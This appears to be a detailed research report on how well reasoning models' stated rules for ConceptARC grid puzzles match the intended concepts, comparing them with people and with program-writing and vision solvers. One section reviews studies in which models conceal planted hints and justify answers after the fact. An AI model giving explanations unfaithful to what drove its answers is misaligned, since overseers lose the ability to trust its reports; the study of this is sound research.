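The averages for o3 and Claude are close to those from the full set. Gemini's rate of intended rules is 56 percent, against 46 in the full set, which may be due to a difference in the difficulty of the items, the absence of Python, or both. Its apparent deficit against the other two models is therefore unreliable. The paper's 95 percent confidence intervals for the intended rate are roughly five points either way, but they come from resampling the answers within each item, so they account for variation between runs but not for how the results might differ with another 16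 tasks.

For all three models, the label stayed the same across the three runs on only about 55 percent of items. On the rest, a model given the same puzzle and prompt might write an intended rule on one run and an unintended rule on the next.

That is still much more consistent than chance. If each run's label were assigned at random, at o3's overall rates, all three would match about 25 percent of the time (arithmetic). So o3 reliably finds the intended rule on some tasks and reliably misses it on others, while on a large group in between the result varies from run to run.

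o3's grids were more consistent than its rules. A grid can only be right or wrong, while a rule has more possible labels, so some difference is to be expected. But it also means that o3 sometimes solved an item on every run while giving different kinds of rule for it. Claude's grids were the least consistent, perhaps partly because this is the setting in which it lost the most points to layout.

This variation makes it harder to say whether a model "has" a concept. Over all its classified answers to digit puzzles, o3 wrote an intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 items, compared with 275 in its best single setting. Claude did so for 346 items and Gemini for 326. At least one of the three models found the intended rule for 454 items, or about 95 percent, but on many of those the models did not consistently produce it rather than other rules that fit.

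People did better still, with at least one participant writing the intended rule for 476 items. The number may be higher because the study has no rules from people who got the grid wrong. But this compares a group of people with individual models. The paper gives no figure for any single person, so we can't say whether a typical participant would have covered more items than o3 if asked several times.

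### How far to trust the labels

All of these figures depend on people's judgement of what a sentence means, which Beger and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. They know of no objective or automatic way to classify the rules.

The first and second raters agreed on 84.8 percent of the rules, with a kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

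κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two published numbers imply a *p*ₑ of about 49 percent, so the observed agreement was 70 percent of the way from there to full agreement. This is decent for a judgement of this kind, but two informed readers still differed at first on roughly one rule in seven. The second rater reviewed the first rater's labels, and if that meant seeing each label beforehand, two fully independent raters would probably have agreed less.

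Rater error alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between o3 and people. If the raters disagreed about o3's correct grids as often as about everything else, they disagreed on about 55 of the 363. Even if every one of those disputes ended with an "unintended" or "incorrect" label that should have been "intended", which is implausible, the share of o3's correct grids without the intended rule would fall from 27 percent to about 12 percent, still above the human figure. The exact share is therefore uncertain.

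Some of the variation between runs comes from real changes in the models' rules, because disagreement between raters can't explain all of it either. Two readers of the same rule agreed 85 percent of the time, whereas the labels for two runs of the same model on the same item matched only 66 to 71 percent of the time.

The paper doesn't say whether the raters could see the output grid while they labelled a rule. The team had access to both at some point, because it separately checked whether rules and grids matched (they did in over 90 percent of cases). A rater who knows that the grid is right may read a vague rule generously. That would make the share of correct grids with unintended rules look smaller than it is, and would exaggerate the difference between 96 and 55 percent in the table above. It would not explain Claude's 64 intended rules with wrong grids, because seeing a wrong grid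 would have made a rater less likely to label the rule as intended.

The raters also knew what the tasks were for. Arseny Moskvichev and Melanie Mitchell, who created ConceptARC with Victor Odouard, are both on the team. This helps in deciding what a task's designer intended, but nobody outside the team did any of the labelling. The team has posted the rules and its labels online, so others can check the labels.

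In a check that relies less on reading each rule, the researchers listed words that express each concept, such as "middle" and "midpoint" for "center", and counted how many rules contained at least one. For 13 of the 16 concepts, people's rules used such words more often than the models' rules did, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers chose the words themselves and call the result preliminary. A model can also express a concept without using any of the listed words, as o3 nearly did when it described the middle cell by its index in a list.

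### How fair the comparison with people is

The human figures are the weakest part of the study. Beger and colleagues partly concede this, calling the difference "suggestive" and asking for further human studies to clarify it.

People saw the puzzles as pictures while the models read them as digits, so only the models could break a tie by a colour's numeric value. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from the format. The format is unlikely to explain the whole gap, at least for o3. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced far fewer correct grids, and about 30 percent of those still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. People could also have written rules about the smallest shapes, since size is as visible in a picture as in digits.

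The missing human rules create more uncertainty. For 18.8 percent of people's correct grids, the participant gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. If the rule in every such case was unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would rise from about 7 to 26 percent, almost the same as o3's and higher than Claude's. That is unlikely, since only 8.9 percent of the rules that could be classified were of those kinds. For people to match even Claude's 19 percent, about 60 percent of the unclassified rules would have to be unintended or incorrect. The missing rules therefore probably don't explain the gap between people and o3 or Gemini, though this is somewhat less certain for Claude.

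o3 and Claude both stated the intended rule on 57 percent of items. The human figure can only be given as a wide range, because there are no data on people's rules for wrong grids. The minimum is 54 percent of all first attempts, the share with a correct grid and a rule that raters confirmed as intended (73 percent times 74 percent). The figure would be about 66 percent if the unclassified rules for correct grids were like the classified ones, not counting anyone who understood the task but made a mistake in the drawing. The maximum is about 95 percent. People probably stated the intended rule more often than the models overall, but the data don't prove it.

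An earlier version of the paper overstated the gap between o3 and people. It compared o3's rate of unintended rules on all items, about 29 percent, with a human rate of 2.7 percent. But the human figure included only rules that came with correct grids, because no other human rules existed, while almost half of o3's unintended rules came with wrong grids. Counting only rules that came with correct grids, o3's figure is about 16 percent of all items, which is still several times the human figure.

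The selection of participants also favoured people. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded the weakest participants, which removed some of the worst human rules from the data, but the models' rules were not filtered in this way.

People and models also differ, more subtly, in how they write rules. The human rule in the table above refers only to "the top object", and the reader fills in what counts as an object. Models tend to spell out a procedure, with thresholds, cell counts and tie-breakers, which gives a rater more places to find something the designer didn't intend. Some people who wrote a short, natural rule may have had a muddled idea of how it would apply to a harder case, and the label wouldn't reflect that. It is hard to say how much this matters, but it can't account for rules such as Gemini's, which use a different property altogether.

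### Newer models and harder tasks

Beger and colleagues labelled rules only for these three models, all from 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have risen a great deal since, but the higher accuracy could come from more intended rules or from better unintended ones. o3 showed an example of each. Its gain from extra effort came with more intended rules when it had Python, and mostly with more unintended rules when it did not. The 27 percent was measured for o3 at one setting, and there is no good reason to assume that it holds for a 2026 model or that it has fallen to the human level.

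The study also covers only ConceptARC, whose tasks are simple by design. The researchers think the original ARC tasks may be more resistant to shortcuts, and they knew of no earlier research on this. Harder tasks often combine several ideas, so fewer accidental patterns might fit all the demonstrations. Rules for such tasks would also be harder to label, because a rule might capture one intended idea and miss another.

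The human data for such a study already exist. *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) covers all 800 public tasks of the original corpus. It contains attempts by over 1,700 people, their written descriptions of the rules, and a step-by-step record of how they edited the grids. According to Beger and colleagues, an analysis of those descriptions found that people relied on the expected core knowledge of objects, geometry and number. A researcher could collect rules from current models on the same tasks and have raters label both sets without knowing which rules came from people.

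## What the unintended rules look like

The label "correct-unintended" covers rules ranging from a roundabout way of saying "outside" to a five-step program unrelated to the puzzle's concept. In an appendix, Beger and colleagues describe six recurring types, with an example or two of each, but don't count how many rules belong to each type. The types overlap, and some rules fit none of them. The examples come from runs at different effort levels, some with Python and some without. Models often write a different rule on the next run, so an example may not be typical of how a model approaches that puzzle.

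### Digits used as quantities

One "above and below" task asks the solver to find a colour that is out of place and extend it upwards. Here is a made-up demonstration of the same kind:

```
before       after
0 3 3 3 0    0 3 8 3 0
0 3 3 3 0    0 3 8 3 0
0 3 8 3 0    0 3 8 3 0
0 3 3 3 0    0 3 3 3 0
```

In one task, a person sees a green block with one cyan cell, and the cyan extends from that cell to the top of the block. o3's rule used the digits that encode the colours. It started from every cell with the largest digit in the grid and moved up the column, overwriting the other colour until that colour ended. This rule fits both of the task's demonstrations because the out-of-place colour happens to have the higher digit in each.

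If we swap the two colours, the rule fails:

```
before       intended     o3's rule
0 8 8 8 0    0 8 3 8 0    0 8 8 8 0
0 8 8 8 0    0 8 3 8 0    0 8 8 8 0
0 8 3 8 0    0 8 3 8 0    0 8 8 8 0
0 8 8 8 0    0 8 8 8 0    0 8 8 8 0
```

The 8 beneath the 3 now overwrites it, so the rule erases the one cell it should have extended.

Coincidences like this are common. If a designer picks colours without thinking about their digits, the out-of-place colour will have the higher digit in both demonstrations a quarter of the time and the lower digit in both another quarter, so about half of such two-demonstration tasks allow a rule based on which digit is larger. A third demonstration would cut that to a quarter, but a model can also try other properties, such as whether a digit is odd or even, and Beger and colleagues found rules that used such properties. They saw this type of rule most often in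 tasks where the solver has to select or overwrite colours according to their position. Claude's "second smallest" rule for the middle-colour task is another example.

### Neighbouring cells in place of objects

Gemini's rule for the "inside and outside" task belongs to this type. It removed magenta cells if they touched background connected to the edge of the grid. As we saw, this rule misses the centre of a solid block outside the shape. It can also delete cells that many people would call "inside". If a three-sided box stands against the edge of the grid, so that the edge forms its fourth wall, the background in the box reaches the edge, and the rule would delete magenta cells touching it.

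o3 used a cruder test on a "clean up" task, where the solver has to remove stray cells and keep the real objects. Its rule recoloured each cell according to the majority colour among the four cells next to it. A lone stray cell has neighbours of some other colour, so it disappears, while a cell in the middle of a large object stays as it is.

The rule fails on thin objects. In a yellow line one cell thick on a black background, the cell at each end has one yellow neighbour and three black ones, so the rule turns it black and the line gets shorter. Changing the threshold wouldn't help. When two stray yellow cells sit side by side, each has the same mix of neighbours as the end of a line, but the stray cells should be removed and the ends of the line should stay. No rule based only on a cell's four neighbours can get both cases right, because they differ in the size and shape of the whole object.

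### Long procedures

An "extract objects" task shows a repeating pattern, and the answer is a single copy of it. o3, which had received this puzzle as an image and could run Python, proposed roughly the following:

1. Take the most common colour as the background.
2. Delete the background cells from each row and push the remaining cells to the left.
3. In each row, find the shortest sequence that repeats to make up the whole row. Cut or extend all the rows to the length of the longest such sequence.
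4. Drop any empty rows.
5. Find the shortest block of rows that repeats down the grid, and keep one copy.

Beger and colleagues confirm that these steps produce the right output on every demonstration. But if the pattern were made of separate, solid two-by-two red squares, every non-empty row after step 2 would be a string of red cells, and the shortest repeating sequence would be one red cell. The rows would then all be the same, so step 5 would keep only one. The output would be a single red cell instead of the two-by-two square a person would draw. An object with a hole would also give the wrong output, because step 2 would close the hole.

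Beger and colleagues suspect that models turn to rules like this after simpler patterns have failed. If so, fitting the demonstrations is weaker evidence for such a rule than for a short one. There are far more five-step procedures than one-step ones, so a solver that keeps adding steps will eventually find one that fits a few demonstrations by chance.

### Measurements that go along with the concept

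Some rules replace the concept with a measurement that happens to give the same answer. For example, Claude's density rule for overlapping shapes took the sparsest colour to be the bottom shape. The rule fails when a hollow frame lies on top of a solid square.

Position in the grid can serve the same purpose. In another "extract objects" task, a shape lies on top of a background pattern, and one person's rule was to take that shape as the answer. o3's rule was to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, crop the grid to the smallest rectangle containing that colour, and blank out everything else in the crop. This rule fits the demonstrations because the shape never reaches the top row or the left column in them, while the pattern's colours do. If the shape moved into the top left corner, its colour would no longer be missing from the first row and column,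 and the rule would fail.

This rule probably works because people who draw an object on a background tend to put it near the middle, and puzzle designers have no reason to vary its position when the concept doesn't depend on it.

### One case per demonstration

In a "complete shape" task, a grey template shows what a coloured shape should become. o3's rule did not use the template. It deleted the most common colour and then chose the final shape by the number of coloured cells, with a separate case for each demonstration. The deletion worked because grey was the most common colour every time, so this rule also relies on a measurement that correlates with the concept.

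A rule with one case per demonstration can fit any set of demonstrations, as long as some feature distinguishes the inputs, so the fit is no evidence that the solver has understood anything. If a new grid had the same number of coloured cells as one of the demonstrations but a different template, o3's rule would draw the shape from that demonstration. If the number of coloured cells were new, none of the rule's cases would apply.

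Tasks with only two plausible outputs make this easier still. In the "horizontal and vertical" task with the cyan line, o3 ignored the orientation of the coloured pieces and based its answer on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. If a task has one demonstration of each output, a rule based on any yes-or-no feature that differs between the two input grids will fit both demonstrations, and there may be dozens of such features. As we worked out earlier, such a rule has an even chance of passing a test grid. A designer could expose o3's rule by adding or removing a cyan cell without turning the pieces, which would change o3's answer but not the correct one.

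### Which concepts attract them

On digit puzzles, the unintended share of fitting rules varied widely around its 30 percent average, with a standard deviation of 16 points across concepts. The three concepts with the highest shares have little in common in how hard they are for people or for models:

| Concept | Unintended share of fitting rules | o3 accuracy | Claude accuracy | Gemini accuracy | Human accuracy |
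|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom, in a stack | 71% | 53% | 50% | 47% | 70% |
| Clean up | 52% | 47% | 47% | 23% | 89% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 45% | 70% | 63% | 53% | 68% |
| All 16 concepts | 30% | 76% | 55% | 60% | 73% |

Puzzles with stacked shapes are hard for models because a flat grid has no depth, so the solver has to see a partly covered shape as a whole shape with something in front of it. Beger and colleagues aren't surprised that models fall back on shortcuts on these puzzles. Few of the models' rules mentioned depth. Most used density or whether the rectangles around the shapes overlapped.

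People find "clean up" the easiest concept, so general difficulty can't explain its high share. Cleaning up a picture requires deciding what the real objects are before looking at individual cells. Beger and colleagues report that models were good at spotting simple line patterns, such as alternating stripes, but struggled to recognise individual objects. They suggest that models lack a strong "prior" for objects, meaning a tendency to divide a scene into objects before considering other descriptions.

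Neither account works well for "horizontal and vertical", where the models' accuracy was close to their overall average. This may be because these tasks often come down to a choice between two directions, so rules based on many different irrelevant features can give the right answer.

These shares depend heavily on how the designers drew a few puzzles. Each concept has only ten tasks, and the three test grids in a task share demonstrations. One task with an easy shortcut can therefore add several unintended rules to its concept's total, and another ten tasks on the same concept might give quite a different share.

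Beger and colleagues found that the rules relied on the same methods across different concepts: drawing a rectangle around a colour, checking a cell's four or eight neighbours, and tracing a path to the edge of the grid or of an object. They describe these methods as a general-purpose toolbox. All three are standard in image-processing code, which may be where the models learned them. A model could combine them differently for each task, which would get around ConceptARC's safeguard of ten varied tasks per concept.

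### Objects and cells

The researchers also noticed that people's rules tended to be about objects while models' rules tended to be about the grid. To measure this, they read through the rules and drew up two lists of words:

- Object words: object, shape, square, rectangle, rectangular, line, triangle, triangular, pyramid, diamond, cross, polygon.
- Grid words: cell, pixel, row, column, value, number, neighbor, neighborhood, index, subgrid, coordinate.

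A script reduced each word to its basic form, so that "rows" counted as "row", and then counted the rules that contained at least one word from a given list. A rule could count towards both lists. In one run of the top-and-bottom task, o3 wrote that the solver should remove any object touching the topmost or bottommost non-empty row. The raters labelled this rule, which contains both "object" and "row", as intended.

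The comparison covers only rules that came with correct grids, because people's rules are available only for those. It includes 2,456 rules from people, 363 from o3, 290 from Gemini and 261 from Claude, all for puzzles written as digits. Beger and colleagues found that people's rules were substantially more likely than the models' rules to contain an object word and less likely to contain a grid word.

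Models used fewer object words than people whether the rules were intended, unintended or incorrect, so part of the difference has nothing to do with whether the solver found the intended concept. The models' unintended rules also contained noticeably fewer object words than their intended ones, while people's did not. When people miss the designer's idea, they seem to settle on a different idea about objects, while models tend to leave objects out. But this comparison rests on only 122 unintended rules from people and 158 from the three models combined.

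Beger and colleagues call the analysis preliminary because choosing the words took judgement and manual inspection. They chose the words after reading the same rules they then analysed, so the lists may partly reflect differences they had already noticed.

Some of the words are also ambiguous. People often call a single cell a "square", as Moskvichev and colleagues do when they describe black as the colour of unfilled "grid squares". Someone who writes "fill in the blue squares" would count as using an object word, though the rule is about cells. This probably exaggerates the human preference for objects. "Number" is on the grid list, but "the number of shapes" is an idea about objects and belongs to the core knowledge that ARC is built on. Classifying it as a grid word could bias the results in either direction.

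One remedy is to train a text classifier to try to tell human rules from model rules, then examine which words it relied on. Those words would not depend on anyone's expectations. According to Beger and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* trained a simple classifier of this kind to work out which task a person's rule described.

### Whether the digits explain the difference

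Only the models worked from digits, which may explain why their rules refer to rows and values. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, and say that nobody has tested this. They argue that this doesn't affect their main point. Others had taken high scores on this same encoding as a sign that models reason with human-like abstractions, and the models' rules show that a high score doesn't guarantee that.

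The reply works for scores, but not for the comparison of words. If the aim is to show that people and models think about the puzzles differently, the input format is a serious confound, and there are others. The sample sizes match the runs in which models could use Python, which suggests that the rules came from those runs. A model that has just written code to process an array is likely to describe its rule in terms of rows and indices. The models also returned a rule and a grid together in a machine-readable format, while people described their solution in words after solving the puzzle. The researchers left out the rules that models wrote for images because too few came with correct grids, so the word counts can't separate the effect of the input format from the effect of the solver.

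Writing the grids as digits explains only some of the unintended rules. Rules that compare digits depend on that format, and replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols tests for them directly. But other rules rely on density, the majority colour among neighbours or the presence of a cyan cell, all of which are also visible in a picture. When the models received the puzzles as images, about 27 percent of their fitting rules were still unintended, and stacked shapes again had the highest share, at 62.5 percent.

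This evidence has weaknesses. A model that misreads an image can write a rule that looks like a shortcut but accurately describes the misread grid. Models with Python also used image-processing tools on the pictures, so some of their "visual" rules may describe an array of numbers. The evidence also lacks an experiment in which people get the puzzles as digits. If people then wrote rules about rows and values but still captured the intended concepts, the format would explain most of the difference in vocabulary between people and models, but not the models' unintended rules.

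## Whether the stated rule is the rule the model applied

This report has so far treated the rule a model writes as the rule it used. But a reasoning model does most of its work before it writes its answer. It may try a dozen patterns and, if it has Python, run several programs. The rule it then writes is an account of that work, which can omit things or get them wrong.

Beger and colleagues took the rules from the models' answers, not from their reasoning. Their prompt asked for the rule before the grid, but that order is weak evidence that a model followed the rule it stated, because the model could already have worked out the grid while reasoning.

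### Whether the rule matches the grid

The team checked the answers for rule-grid alignment. An answer is aligned if its stated rule describes the grid the model produced, even if both are wrong. All three models could use Python and had a medium reasoning budget.

| Answers in which the rule matched the grid | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles as digits | 98.1% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
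| Puzzles as images | 97.4% | 96.6% | 93.6% |

One team member judged each answer, and the team discussed the doubtful ones. The team left out answers whose grid was missing or malformed, or whose rule was unclear, so the table covers only the clearer cases.

A match between the stated rule and the grid is most informative when the grid is wrong. On digit puzzles, o3 produced 103 wrong grids along with an unintended or incorrect rule. If it had used the designer's idea in those cases and only described it badly, most of the grids should have been right. At most nine of o3's 480 answers failed the alignment check (arithmetic), so in roughly 90 of the 103 cases the wrong grid followed from the stated rule. A few of these cases may have been left out of the check because their grids were malformed. Even so, poor wording can't explain most of o3's unintended rules on the puzzles it failed.

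When the grid is correct, a match is much weaker evidence that the model applied its stated rule, because every rule that gives the right output on the test input will match. Claude's rule for the middle-colour task, "the second smallest of the rarest values", matches its grid, but it would also have matched if Claude had taken the middle cell and then described its choice in a strange way. Conversely, a model could find the grid by counting cells and then write "keep the middle shape", and the raters would label the rule as intended.

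Slight evidence suggests that models sometimes produce the grid first and then write a rule to fit it. On digit puzzles, 23 of o3's correct grids came with a rule that fails on the demonstrations. At most nine answers failed the alignment check, so at least 14 of those 23 rules do describe the test grid. o3 may have already had the grid in these cases and then described it. It may instead have guessed a rule from one demonstration and never checked the others, and 14 cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

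The alignment check seems to have been looser for images. With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0 percent of items but drew the correct grid on only 29.2 percent. It therefore stated the right rule and drew a wrong grid on at least 10.8 percent of items, yet only 2.6 percent of its answers failed the alignment check. Unless malformed grids account for the difference, the raters must have accepted some grids that did not exactly follow the stated rule. They seem to have excused errors that they attributed to misreading the image, such as a wrong grid size or a shape one cell out of place.

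### What planted hints show about explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the written steps are sound reasoning. The labels from the earlier section are closer to a test of validity, since they record whether a rule fits the demonstrations and the concept. A rule can pass that test even if the model didn't use it to produce the grid.

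To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they usually plant one. They add a hint such as "the answer is C" and, when it changes the model's answer, check whether the explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. The ARC equivalent would be a model that chooses a grid and then looks for a rule that produces it.

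*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) bears most directly on ConceptARC, where the stated rules come from models' answers, because it examines reasoning and answers separately. When a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model (one whose parameters anyone can download), the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 87.8 percent of the time and in its answer only 32.8 percent of the time. It acknowledged the hint only in its answer in 0.5 percent of cases and, by subtraction, only in its reasoning in about 55 percent.

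Text planted in a model's reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted an instruction, for instance to leave Einstein out of a list, together with a made-up justification. The inserted text changed what the models wrote, but they didn't disclose it. The problem also occurs without planted text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified answers after the fact and used plainly illogical steps in response to naturally worded questions. Reasoning models did this too, though less than others.

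It would be a mistake to apply these rates to grid puzzles, because a model can take the answer from a hint in a multiple-choice question, but an ARC task includes no such hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and models probably do need it for most ARC tasks. The same review cites evidence that models can keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer, so even when the reasoning is necessary, the last part of it may not affect the answer. The same may be true of the rule stated in the answer, since the model writes it after the reasoning.

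The models also didn't generally leave shortcuts out of their stated rules on ConceptARC, where they wrote rules about digit order and cell density. The published share of unintended rules is too low if the models sometimes described a convoluted procedure as a simple, natural rule, and it may be too high if they sometimes described a simple idea in code-like language. The hint studies don't give a rate for either error.

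Mazes are a closer comparison than multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on 50,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 cells, with each solution preceded by a written record of the steps taken by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. The record's fixed format lets a program check every step. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as thought, reports that models trained entirely on records paired with the wrong mazes still solved mazes about as reliably as models trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two. A model can therefore write steps that have nothing to do with the maze and still find the path. But these models learned to write irrelevant steps from their training data, and there is no reason to think that o3 learned to write irrelevant rules in the same way.

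A more decisive test would alter the model's explanation and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers did this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. For ConceptARC, a researcher could replace "remove the top and bottom shapes" with "remove the two smallest shapes" just before the model writes its grid. If the grid followed the new rule, that would show that the written rule affects the grid to some extent. Beger and colleagues compared rules with grids but did not intervene in this way.

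### Rules that models can't state, or can't follow

A model might also use a rule it can't put into words. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises this possibility for GPT-4 and notes that people can also learn rules they can't articulate. On the inductive puzzles in *MIRAGE* (2024), models were much better at answering new cases than at stating the rule. *MIRAGE* takes this as evidence that the models didn't depend on working out a rule to answer.

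*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games with hidden rules, found that models' ability to state the rule was loosely related to how efficiently they played. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people (1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly). A model could also succeed by recalling similar examples from earlier in the game. This gives some reason to trust a stated rule less from a model than from a person.

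Putting a rule into words can also lose information. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where the solver infers how a language works from a few translated examples. Asking a model to write down its rule and repeatedly refine it greatly reduced accuracy, often to below what the model achieved when simply asked for the answer. The paper attributes this to subtle details being lost when the rule is written down and again at each revision. Some of the vague or incorrect rules that models give alongside correct ConceptARC grids could likewise be poor summaries of the rules they applied.

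The opposite failure is to have the right rule but not carry it out. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested whether the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one condition, the prompt told the model to assume "true", read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as sequences got longer. Claude may likewise have lost its place in some of the 64 cases where it stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Llama 3.1 is an old model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, so current systems may not show the same collapse.

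### Solvers that write a program

These doubts largely disappear if the solver has to answer by writing a program. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with direct prediction. In the paper, induction means finding a function that turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs and then running it on the test input. Transduction means predicting the test output grid from the demonstrations without first constructing a function.

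They trained both kinds of solver from the same small Llama model, on the same synthetic puzzles. The puzzles came from 100 hand-written Python programs, which a language model altered and recombined. With the better of two sets of training data, the program-writing solver got 18.8 percent of 400 public ARC tasks right, the direct solver 15.3 percent, and a combination of the two 26.5 percent. The combination used a program if one fitted the demonstrations and otherwise used direct prediction.

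In the main comparison, the two kinds of solver mostly solved different tasks. To see whether this was luck, Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points. Solvers of the same kind still solved similar tasks, and the two kinds still differed. A larger version of the system that combined both kinds reached 56.8 percent, against 60.2 percent for the average person. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), all the top scores that year came from combining the two methods, and the best solver of either kind alone scored around 40 percent.

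For the program-writing solver, the rule it used is the program that produced the grid, and anyone can run that program on a new input to see where it fails. But the program may not follow the intended rule. About 9 percent of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the wrong test grid. The share that missed the intended rule is at least that high, because this figure leaves out programs that got the test grid right using an unintended rule.

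Even here, the answer may not come from a single rule. The larger version sampled up to 20,000 programs per task and took a majority vote among the output grids of those that fitted the examples. The answer can therefore be correct without showing which rule or rules produced it.

Li and colleagues also tested the solvers on ConceptARC. Programs did best on concepts such as counting, and direct prediction did best on judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. "Horizontal and vertical" is also one of the concepts for which the 2025 reasoning models wrote the most unintended rules. Perhaps such concepts are easy to recognise but hard to state, so a model asked for an explicit rule gives a different one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies used very different models.

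A reasoning model with Python may run a program and copy the output, or use the program only to check an idea and then write the grid itself, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. The rule in its answer doesn't show which it did.

### Solvers that state no rule

Some solvers produce no words or code. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treat each task as turning one image into another. Their model, VARC, has only 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained only on ARC-style grids. It scored 54.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with two tries, and a combination of several versions scored 60.4 percent.

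VARC stores something like a rule in a task embedding, a list of 512 numbers specific to one task. All tasks share the rest of the network, called the backbone. For a new task, VARC starts with a random embedding and trains for about a minute on the demonstrations and on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of them. This test-time training adjusts both the embedding and the backbone. The adjusted network then turns the test input into an output.

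The Tiny Recursive Model from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) is even smaller, with 7 million parameters, and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it starts with a draft grid and improves it in up to 16 steps, each time updating a set of internal numbers and then the grid. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) says that the network in this family of solvers isn't given the demonstrations when it answers, so everything it has learned from them about the task has to reach the test input through a learned embedding.

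When a neural network solves a puzzle, "the rule it used" could mean the function that the trained network computes. That function certainly exists, and researchers can explore it by testing the network on new grids. The phrase could also mean, more narrowly, a part of the network that holds the rule and that researchers can read or alter. A network might compute the right function on most inputs without having such a part.

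Deliège, Beger and colleagues looked for the rule in VARC's embeddings (*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, 2026). With the original training method, they mostly didn't find it. Freezing the embedding at random values or zeros hardly reduced VARC's score, so the backbone could work almost as well without a learned embedding. Whatever VARC had learned about the task was spread across 18 million adjusted parameters.

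They then changed the method to freeze the backbone at test time and train only the embedding, less than 0.01 percent of the parameters, so that everything specific to the task had to be encoded in those 512 numbers. To test whether the embeddings now held the rule, they gave VARC copies of tasks it had already learned and checked whether each copy's embedding was close to the original task's. They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting a label from the embedding.

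| Test of the embedding | Chance | Original method | Embedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old embedding among the five nearest (ARC-AGI-1) | 1.3% | 6.5% | 86.3% |
| Probe names the concept (ConceptARC, 16 concepts) | 6.2% | 21.3% | 60.6% |
| Probe names the rule (15 simple known rules) | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |

The known rules in the last row combine up to two simple operations on a single coloured cell, such as moving it left or making it grow. A probe usually shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. The evidence is stronger here because only the embedding changed from task to task, so when VARC solved a task this way, the embedding must have determined which transformation the frozen backbone performed.

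But training only the embedding solved just 17.2 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 test tasks with two tries, compared with 53.8 percent for the original method. Training the embedding first and the backbone afterwards raised the score to 55.2 percent, but the readable embedding is then again only part of what produces the grid. For most of the tasks VARC can solve, researchers still can't identify the rule it applied.

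Another experiment shows how an embedding can look more abstract than it is. Deliège and colleagues trained VARC on tasks that move a single cell by up to five places in each direction. When they plotted the embeddings, "three right, two up" and the other moves lay on an almost regular grid, as if the model had learned distance and direction. VARC could often perform an unseen move if it had trained on the moves on either side of it, but it could not go beyond the moves it had trained on. After learning to move a cell one place and three places to the right, it could not combine the two into a move of four. A person who understood "move right by some number of cells" would find four no harder than three.

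### Looking inside a reasoning model

Researchers can compare the internal states of language models, although these models have no task embedding. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates ConceptARC-style tasks and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts. The program builds a task from a layout (what is in the grid), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them). The researchers fed the demonstrations to Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight reasoning model, and recorded its internal state at the end of the third demonstration.

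They then asked which tasks had similar states. They compared a task with two others, one that shared its action and one that had a different action. If actions made no difference, the task with the same action would be closer half the time. At the layer where actions mattered most, it was closer 73.4 percent of the time. The figure was 64.5 percent for shared concepts, 62.5 percent for shared layouts and 57.7 percent for shared selectors. When they compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure for actions fell slightly, to 71.6 percent. The figures for VARC's embeddings were higher, at 86.2 percent for actions and 70.8 percent for concepts.

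So the model's states reflect what happens to the objects more than the concept the designer had in mind. A concept such as "inside and outside" lies mostly in the selector, which is the weakest of the four. The states still carry some information about it, though. Within VARC's cluster of tasks that extend an object's edge, for example, tasks about objects inside a container form a separate group from tasks about objects outside one.

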